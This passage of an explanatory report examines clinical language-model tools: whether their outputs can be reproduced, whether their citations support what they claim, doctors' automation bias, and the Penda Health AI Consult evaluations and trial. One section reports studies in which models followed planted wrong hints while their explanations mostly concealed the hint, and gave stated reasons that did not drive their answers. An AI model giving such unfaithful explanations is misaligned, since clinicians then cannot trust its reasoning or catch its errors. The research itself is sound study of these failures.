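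| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's rewritten calculations | 42 seconds for 1,000 requests instead of 26 (55 in the first version) |
| SGLang's repeatable mode, as Gond and colleagues measured it | Up to 56% less output per second |
| BlockLock, faster version | 0.5 to 0.8% more time than ordinary batches |
| *EigenAI* | About 1.8% more time |

These teams used different models, chips and baselines, so the table can't show which method is best. Qi and colleagues compared two methods directly and found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, took more than twice as long as BlockLock for the same work.

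Another approach is to round less. Yuan and colleagues found that with 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and kept divergence below 3.4%. That may be good enough for research, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will repeat its answers.

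These slowdowns seem tolerable for a single hospital. With the slowdown Thinking Machines Lab reported, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take about 16, which is soon enough for anyone deciding when to restart a blood thinner. But a company with millions of users would have to buy many more chips to give them all the same service.

### Who offers repeatable answers in 2026

Hospitals that run their own models can turn on a setting that makes outputs repeatable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. SGLang, another program for running models, has a similar setting, which its *Deterministic Inference* describes as off by default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% when the setting was released. SGLang's setting also works at temperatures above zero if each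 request includes a seed.

A seed only repeats one draw, however. If the apixaban tool outputs "four weeks" one time in five, about a fifth of all seeds would make it give that answer every time anyone reran that exact prompt. An investigator could then reproduce the error easily, but the tool could give a different answer for a patient with a slightly different chart, even with the same seed.

Customers of commercial services have fewer controls. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that repeatable output was largely confined to debugging and verification. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set GPT-5's temperature.

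A hospital in Texas ran into similar limits when it used Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies, to remove names, dates and other identifying details from children's cancer notes (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*). The Bedrock interface it used had no seed setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected any temperature setting.

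The researchers processed ten notes five times each to measure how much variation remained. They scored each run by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses an identifier or deletes something it should have kept. With one pass of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of zero, the scores ranged only from 0.905 to 0.910. When Sonnet removed the identifiers and Opus then checked the result, the scores ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, and the number of apparently needless deletions from 116 to 327.

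Palacios and colleagues attribute the variation to Amazon's infrastructure. Ordinary random sampling may explain some of the variation in Opus, since nobody could set its temperature to zero. The result is still a reason for caution about clinical agents, which also pass one model's output on to another step. The single pass was steady, but this is weaker evidence about treatment advice, because copying out a note with the names removed involves few choices.

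### When the model or the input changes

Fixing the order of the additions helps only if the model and its input are the same as before. On a commercial service, either can change without the hospital knowing. Palacios and colleagues point out that a model on Bedrock can be updated while its name stays the same, so they claim their results only for the weeks when they ran the tests.

Model versions can also disappear quickly. In *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, Watter, Engel and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, under a version name in use in November 2025, to describe the datasets behind biomedical articles. By the time the paper came out in September 2026, that name no longer worked, so nobody could use the same version again.

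Watter and colleagues list two further problems. When a service is busy, it may silently send a request to a compressed version of the model or to a substitute. Their software also read web pages, some of which contained a session number that changed on every visit. The number went into the prompt with the rest of the page, so the model never received exactly the same input twice. The researchers left the temperature and seed at their default settings because fixing them wouldn't have made the whole process repeatable.

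A doctor can ask a clinical product the same question twice and the model may still receive different text. The product adds standing instructions that the doctor doesn't see, and these change if the maker rewrites them or the software inserts today's date. A search for guidelines may also return a new article. Some of these changes are desirable, since a tool should use the current guideline. But an investigator has to be able to tell whether an answer changed because of a new guideline or a rounding error in the model's computation, which is one reason to log everything the model received.

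### What a hospital can do

A hospital has the most control when it runs a fixed model on its own computers. If it saves a copy of the model and switches on repeatable mode, it could rerun the apixaban question years later. It would also have to keep the same kind of chip and the same software versions, because changing either can change the rounding. A small department could even handle requests one at a time, although this is slower. On Bellibatlu and colleagues' computer, four requests took 21.9 seconds one at a time and 8.3 seconds together.

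The main drawback of downloadable models may be lower accuracy. In their review of tools that extract facts from medical text, Sugihara and colleagues write that downloadable models offer local control and reproducibility, while commercial models are more accurate with little tuning and better at complex reasoning. In Palacios and colleagues' test, the gap depended on model size. DeepSeek V3.2, a downloadable model with 685 billion parameters, found 98.3% of the identifying details, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 96.0%, but it also made 2,264 apparently needless deletions, compared with Sonnet's 679. Few hospitals could afford to run a model that large. The smallest model in the test, GPT-oss-20B, cut its output short and did worse than an older program built for the task.

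A frozen model has no information about drugs or guidelines that appeared after its training. The hospital can add current guidelines to the prompt, but each update may change the model's answers, so the hospital has to test the model again each time.

A hospital that wants a leading commercial model can request a specific version instead of "the latest". This costs almost nothing and doesn't reduce accuracy. It prevents an unplanned move to the next model, but not rounding differences, silent updates or withdrawal. The hospital can watch for silent updates by rerunning a fixed set of cases. If it asked the apixaban question 200 times a month, a rise in "four weeks" from 20% to 40% of answers would be far too large to blame on chance. The hospital should also budget for repeating its local validation whenever the company retires a version.

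Majority voting, as in the San Diego sepsis project, works with any model. With the apixaban tool, two single runs disagree 32% of the time. Two majority votes of five runs each disagree 11% of the time, and two of fifteen runs each disagree less than 1% of the time. More runs take more computing. Voting helps little when the model is almost evenly split between two answers. If the split is 51 to 49, two five-run votes still disagree about half the time.

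Majority voting can also make a tool less accurate on the hardest cases. If 60% of runs on a case are wrong, a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time. When Palacios and colleagues took a vote among different models, the share of identifying details found rose from 98.1% to 98.6%, but the vote also made more deletions that appeared needless and cost six times as much as a single pass. For treatment advice, showing the doctor how the votes were split seems better than reporting only the winner.

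The remaining option is to let the model vary and keep the variation away from the decision. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a controlled process doesn't need every model call to be repeatable, as long as the variation doesn't reach the official result. A hospital could have the model read the woman's chart and fill in a short form recording whether a specialist sealed the ulcer, whether the bleeding has stopped, and what her kidney function is. The hospital's specialists would write a rule that uses the form to set the date for restarting apixaban. Two runs that fill in the form the same way would always lead to the same date, even if they word their summaries differently.

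This gives most advocates of repeatable answers what they want, and the hospital can still use a commercial model. It also gives the model the kind of task that models do most consistently. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, the prompt asking for one laboratory value produced the most consistent answers. Facts in free text are harder to extract, as the San Diego project found when its model had to identify infections. If one run misses the sentence about the sealed ulcer, the date still changes, but a doctor can check three boxes against the chart much faster than a page of argument.

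Using a fixed rule makes the software less flexible. Specialists have to write the rule, agree on it and keep it up to date, and they can do that only for decisions they have foreseen. The rule probably won't cover a patient with a sealed ulcer, a mechanical heart valve and an operation planned for next week. The software should pass her case to a doctor, because letting the model decide would bring the variation back.

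## Whether the reasons shown let a clinician catch errors

A doctor who takes over such a case, or who reviews any of the software's advice, has to work largely from the reasons and sources on the screen. US law relies on doctors to check the advice of software it exempts from the device rules. But AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently.

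The reasons and sources a model gives let a clinician catch errors only if they show whether the answer is sound and the clinician notices when it isn't. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

### Whether quotations support the claims

Many clinical tools cite sources, but a link to a long guideline is little help to a doctor with only two minutes. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter arrangement in which the model quotes the exact words that support each claim, so the doctor can check the claim without opening another document.

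The researchers used four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 clinical questions from specific passages in them, so the guidelines should contain the answers. Another model picked out the relevant sections for each question, and all 14 tested models received the same sections. Each model had to write a short answer and follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation and the name of the section it came from.

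Software then checked the answers in four steps:

1. It picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. It looked for a citation attached to each of those sentences.
3. It searched the cited section for the quotation, allowing small differences in formatting or an ellipsis in the middle.
4. A grading model saw only the question, the claim and the quotation. It decided whether the quotation supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

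Two of the researchers also graded 70 claims without seeing the grading model's verdicts. They agreed with the model about as closely as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85).

The table shows eight of the 14 models. The last column also counts claims for which the grading model found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections supplied.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Fully supported after a further search |
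|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models almost never misquoted a guideline, but their claims often went further than their quotations. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The passage it quoted included the recommendation and the dose, but not the 12th week. Only two of about 7,000 claims with genuine quotations outright contradicted what was quoted.

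Claude Opus 5 tended to write longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences need more evidence. Length explains only part of the gap, because Claude's claims also did worse among sentences of similar length. Explicitly telling the models to support every point of a claim helped most of them, but many claims still lacked full support.

The further search suggests that most of the incomplete claims matched the guidelines and that the models had quoted too little. This could make doctors worse at checking the answers, because a doctor who keeps finding the missing details in the guidelines may stop looking and fail to notice when a detail isn't there.

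Suppose the apixaban tool recommends restarting the drug after seven days and quotes guideline advice that most patients should restart blood thinners after a bleed. On another run, it could recommend four weeks with the same quotation. The quotation is genuine, but it fits both recommendations equally well, so it doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

Real questions are probably harder than the ones in this test, because a guideline may not contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a fully supported claim can still be wrong, for example if the guideline is out of date.

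### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A doctor can check a quotation against its source but has no equivalent for checking a model's reasoning. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong, ChatGPT chose the wrong option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%.

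Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while those from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Someone reading only the explanation would usually not have known that a hint had influenced the answer. Mentioning hints more often didn't make Claude better at resisting bad ones.

It is somewhat reasonable for a model to follow an explicit hint, because the user might know the answer. But doctors also put their own opinions into questions, and some of the German trainees used a model to confirm an assessment they had already made. If "I think she should wait four weeks" works like a hint, the tool may return the doctor's opinion with new reasons. Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints, so the effect of a tentative opinion could be much smaller. Another irrelevant cue, placing the right answer in position B in every example question, had almost no effect.

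In a second experiment, the models listed up to five reasons for each answer, each with a phrase copied from the question. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which suggested to the researchers that the stated reasons often didn't determine it.

The deletions are weaker evidence than the hints. A patient's history usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who explained a decision honestly might still stand by it without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues add that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

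*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed facts about the patient, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever" or from "mild" to "severe". The models' reasoning mentioned the new wording in only 10.5% of cases. In 2.9%, the reasoning mentioned the change and the answer also changed. Many of the models were small, such as Llama-3.1-8B, so leading models may do better. Reasoning can also take account of a fact without repeating the exact word.

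The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current testing. It found no clinical study that compares a model's internal workings with its stated reasons. Because nobody can judge faithfulness from the explanation alone, the review recommends experiments that alter the case and look at free-text diagnoses. The doctor who changed the kidney result and then deleted the note about a fall was running a small experiment of this kind.

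### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

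Three physicians scored each doctor's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the drop for those patients was about 28 points.

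The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether incorrect advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate when given incorrect AI recommendations than when they worked alone.

Doctors can also reach the same wrong answer by themselves, and a study that ignores this will exaggerate the effect of the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant running on GPT-4o models displayed suggestions during some of the consultations and ran in the background during the others, without showing the doctor anything.

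When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of consultations, after adjustment, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall the assistant seemed to help, because the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

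People sometimes accept recommendations they distrust. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject a model's advice on 21 invented patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average, but still accepted half of them, compared with 84% of the correct ones. They learned after every case whether the advice had been right, so they had plenty of warning that the tool could be wrong. The participants came from an online panel and the researchers didn't verify their credentials, so this is only rough evidence about clinicians.

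There is less evidence from real clinics, but the best example is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classification program could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the notes of a doctor who accepted one wrong date a week would still look much like everyone else's.

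### When a source makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what doctors do with the sources a tool displays, which most of these experiments didn't. The tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used.

Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer with its passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

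In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. These decisions show how well the doctors could tell good advice from bad:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

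The doctors were very good at resisting wrong advice when the passages didn't seem to support it, but when a passage did seem to support it, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing passages at random. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

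The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the passages. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

Overall, the doctors were right in 141 of the 219 decisions, or 64%. If they had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 171, or 78%. Their checking prevented some errors but lost more correct answers, so a doctor's review does not necessarily make a tool safer.

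The test favoured the tool in one respect, because an exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while on a ward the doctor may know something about the patient that nobody typed in. But the test also made checking unusually easy, because the software highlighted the relevant sentences and the doctors had to rate every passage before they could continue.

### Reasons, lists and repeated answers

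Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared ways of presenting advice. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

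Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The plain diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both differences could be due to chance.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed the advice 80% of the time with the list, 31% with the plain diagnosis and 30% with the step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize the model's mistakes. It did so compared with the list, but it made them no better at rejecting wrong advice than the plain diagnosis did.

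Some of the benefit probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. In cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning, though this left fewer cases to compare.

The list is also the closest test of showing doctors several answers, and the result is discouraging. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five answers looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything that isn't on it.

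No published trial seems to have tested showing clinicians a model's answers from several runs of the same question. Seeing five runs split four to one might affect doctors differently from seeing a ranked list, because the split shows that the tool doesn't always give the same advice. It could also make the majority answer look more certain than it is. A hospital that wants to display the split should test it on its own doctors first.

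### Experience, training and time pressure

Experience seems to partly protect doctors from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

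*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, also found that automation bias was strongest among medical students and decreased with experience. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, more experienced clinicians agreed with the AI more often. That study had only ten participants, so it is weak evidence against the other two.

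None of these three experiments tested advice from a real language model. Experience may also help less when a doctor asks about another specialty, as many OpenEvidence users do.

The 20-hour AI course wasn't enough to prevent the harm in the Pakistani trial. Every doctor in the trial had taken it, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

There is little direct evidence on time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measurement from tissue images was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

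The 7% looks low partly because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right or the expert already agreed with it. CORA misled the dermatologists in 17 decisions, which is 35% of those in which it could have misled them but only 2% of all their decisions. A hospital given a figure like the 2% by a vendor should also ask how often the tool was wrong.

Choudhury and colleagues gave some participants 45 seconds per case, but those participants also saw different cases, so the effect of the time limit is unknown. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. If so, a junior doctor at night is most likely to accept without checking the tool's date for restarting apixaban, because the question is hard and looking up the answer takes time.

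### The dispute over explanations

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that explanations of medical AI were giving people false reassurance. Their article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, was about methods such as heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A heat map might highlight the right part of the lung without showing what the model detected there. The doctor then assumes the model had a sensible reason and trusts it too much. Ghassemi and colleagues thought thorough validation was a better basis for trust.

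Written reasoning states what each finding is supposed to mean, but the hint experiments show that it can omit the information that decided the answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even when the explanations contained significant errors. It also cites a study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice.

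People who favour checkable sources can accept all of this, because a doctor can judge a guideline passage without knowing how the model arrived at its answer. The exact quotations that Zhang and colleagues tested are appealing for this reason, though the researchers also warn that people may treat the presence of a citation as proof.

The newer experiments give both sides some support. The dermatologists who abandoned correct answers were reading real passages, so these can give false reassurance, just as heat maps and a model's own account of its reasoning can. Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which even random citations increased people's trust in a model's answers. However, the dermatologists kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they could see no support for CORA's wrong one. This suggests that doctors can use sources to catch errors if the sources obviously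 don't match the answer.

Unfortunately, obvious mismatches seem to be rare. Of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a genuine quotation, the quotation partly supported 399 and gave no support to only two. Showing sources is still better than showing reasoning alone, because a doctor can discover that something is missing. But a hospital shouldn't assume that doctors will catch errors just because the tool shows its sources.

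Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools could warn doctors when a search finds only weak evidence, and distinguish passages that prove an answer from those that only cover the same subject. Tools could also require an explicit check before a doctor revises an answer. These ideas still need testing, preferably in an experiment that randomly pairs right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant, contradictory or missing sources. For the woman with the ulcer, the most useful warning might be a mark beside "seven days" showing that the quoted passage contains no date.

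## Whether tests before deployment predict performance in care

Doctors miss many of a tool's errors, so a hospital needs to know how often the tool will be wrong before switching it on. Tools are usually tested in stages, on a benchmark of standard questions, on old patient records, in a shadow deployment, in a supervised pilot and sometimes in a randomized trial. AI Consult is one of the few tools with published results from most of these stages. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and an internship. AI Consult reads what the clinical officer types into the record and points out possible mistakes.

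### How a benchmark scores advice

OpenAI released HealthBench, probably the best-known test of medical conversation, in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports 48,000 criteria in total, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and following instructions.

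Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something a reply shouldn't do. The score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. Physicians might write these criteria for the question about apixaban:

- recommends restarting about a week after the bleed (10 points)
- weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of another bleed (6 points)
- asks whether a specialist has sealed the ulcer (4 points)
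- recommends waiting several weeks without a good reason (−8 points)

A reply that recommends seven days and weighs the risks but asks no questions scores 16 of 20 points (80%). A reply that weighs the risks and asks about the ulcer but recommends four weeks scores 2 points (10%). If four of five replies are like the first and one is like the second, the average score is 66% and the lowest is 10%.

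HealthBench includes a worst-case score. OpenAI collects up to 16 replies to each conversation, keeps the lowest score and averages these across conversations. The worst-case score was about a third below the ordinary average, so a model averaging 60% would fall to about 40%. Models were also still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. The average is a better guide to what a typical patient would get, since patients wouldn't normally receive the worst of 16 replies. The worst-case score shows how bad an unlucky reply can be, although taking the lowest of 16 scores also picks out replies that the grader mistakenly marked too harshly.

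When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' replies. OpenAI has since released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, built around the work clinicians bring to ChatGPT: questions about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to its abstract, at least three physicians worked on the marking scheme for each example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on the test even when they had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI made both the model and the test, and it chose examples partly because they were difficult for its own leading models. The scores are therefore hard to convert into an error rate for ordinary questions.

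A test closer to Penda's work, *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, used 507 written cases from Kenya. Physicians rated answers from five models and from Kenyan clinicians without knowing their source. The models did better in 9 of 11 areas. On following guidelines, for example, they averaged 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5, while the clinicians averaged 2.86. GPT-4o wasn't among the five, so this is only indirect evidence about AI Consult. The models also started from a finished description of the patient, whereas AI Consult relies on what a busy clinical officer has found out and typed in.

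### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose a hospital runs a tool once on each of 300 cases and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test can rule out rates well above 1%, but not a rate of about 1%. At Penda, which has some 400,000 visits a year, a 1% rate would mean 4,000 serious errors a year. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. These figures assume the test cases are a fair sample of the patients the tool will see.

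Running each case once also hides which patients are at risk. Suppose 15 of the 300 cases are patients who bled while taking a blood thinner. The tool gives seriously wrong advice in a fifth of its runs on these cases and never makes a serious error on the others, so its overall rate of serious error is 1%. One run per case would produce about three serious errors and miss the risk to the other 12 patients. Ten runs per case would produce at least one serious error for about 13 of the 15, enough for somebody to notice what these patients have in common.

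Running the same cases more times can't replace testing more patients. Thirty cases run ten times each produce 300 answers, as many as 300 cases run once. But if the tool always fails with a condition that 1% of patients have, a random sample of 30 patients has a 74% chance of including none of them.

### Two reviews of the same tool

Penda's first version of AI Consult gave feedback when a clinical officer clicked a button. The company's quality team scored its advice in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found no unsafe advice. Of the 100 responses, 85 scored 4 or 5, 14 scored 3, and one could not be judged because the record contained too little information.

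A larger review of the first version was less favourable. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%) and considered 37 of these (2.5% of all records) a major concern.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. If the true rate were 7.8%, the probability of finding nothing harmful in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. If only major concerns count, the probability rises to 8%, so Penda's team may have overlooked or excused the minor ones. The tool's instructions may also have changed between the reviews. A hospital shown an audit that found no harm should ask who graded the cases and what they counted as harm.

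The physicians also judged that 99% of the responses followed local guidelines, yet about one response in 13 contained harmful advice. Some of the mistakes would be hard to anticipate in a benchmark written elsewhere. The model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

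Clinical officers had used the tool during these visits, so the review could also show how they responded to bad advice. They included 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, at least in part, in their final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. A review of records from before the tool was introduced could have measured the quality of its advice, but not how many clinical officers followed it.

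### Silent warnings and live ones

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks each stage of a visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinical officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing. Penda randomly chose half of its clinical officers to receive the tool and ran a shadow deployment for the other half, with the warnings hidden.

At first the warnings made little difference. Both groups ended 35 to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, although only one group could see the warnings. When Penda's staff sat in with clinical officers, they found that the advice arrived too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Nobody had noticed the slowdown in earlier testing. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached its staff and told them how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved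 warnings then fell to 20% of visits in the group that could see them and stayed at about 40% in the other.

A shadow deployment would have counted two cases as successes for AI Consult even though both patients died. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in the shadow group, where the tool had raised several red warnings that the clinical officer couldn't see. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. That visit was early in the rollout, when red warnings didn't always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinical officer saw them.

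Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666. After the first month, clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. During the first month, before coaching began, the reduction was 4% and could have been due to chance. The tool used GPT-4o throughout, so no test of the model alone could have predicted how much the tool would help.

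The patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients responded to the follow-up calls. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

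The lower error rates also warrant caution. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The physicians judged only the notes, which were longer in the group with the tool, so they may have mistaken better note-taking for better care.

GPT-4.1's grades of the notes showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% from the physicians' grades. The model agreed with the physicians more closely than they agreed with each other, which is the usual argument for trusting an automated grader. Korom and colleagues suggest that the AI group's notes may have suited a language model grader because a language model had already assessed them during the visit. Close agreement with physicians therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how much a tool improves care.

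### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a more independent test that followed almost immediately. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

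The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the groups' uneven spread across clinics and for differences between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

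Clinical officers with AI Consult again wrote better notes and plans. The odds that reviewers judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinical officer had the tool. Reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and found 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The first audit, of 100 cases, had suggested a much smaller problem, but it covered a different version of the tool and did not concentrate on red warnings.

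The benchmarks correctly predicted that a language model could improve what clinicians write down, but patients' health did not measurably improve. One reason may be that 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool, which left little to improve. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

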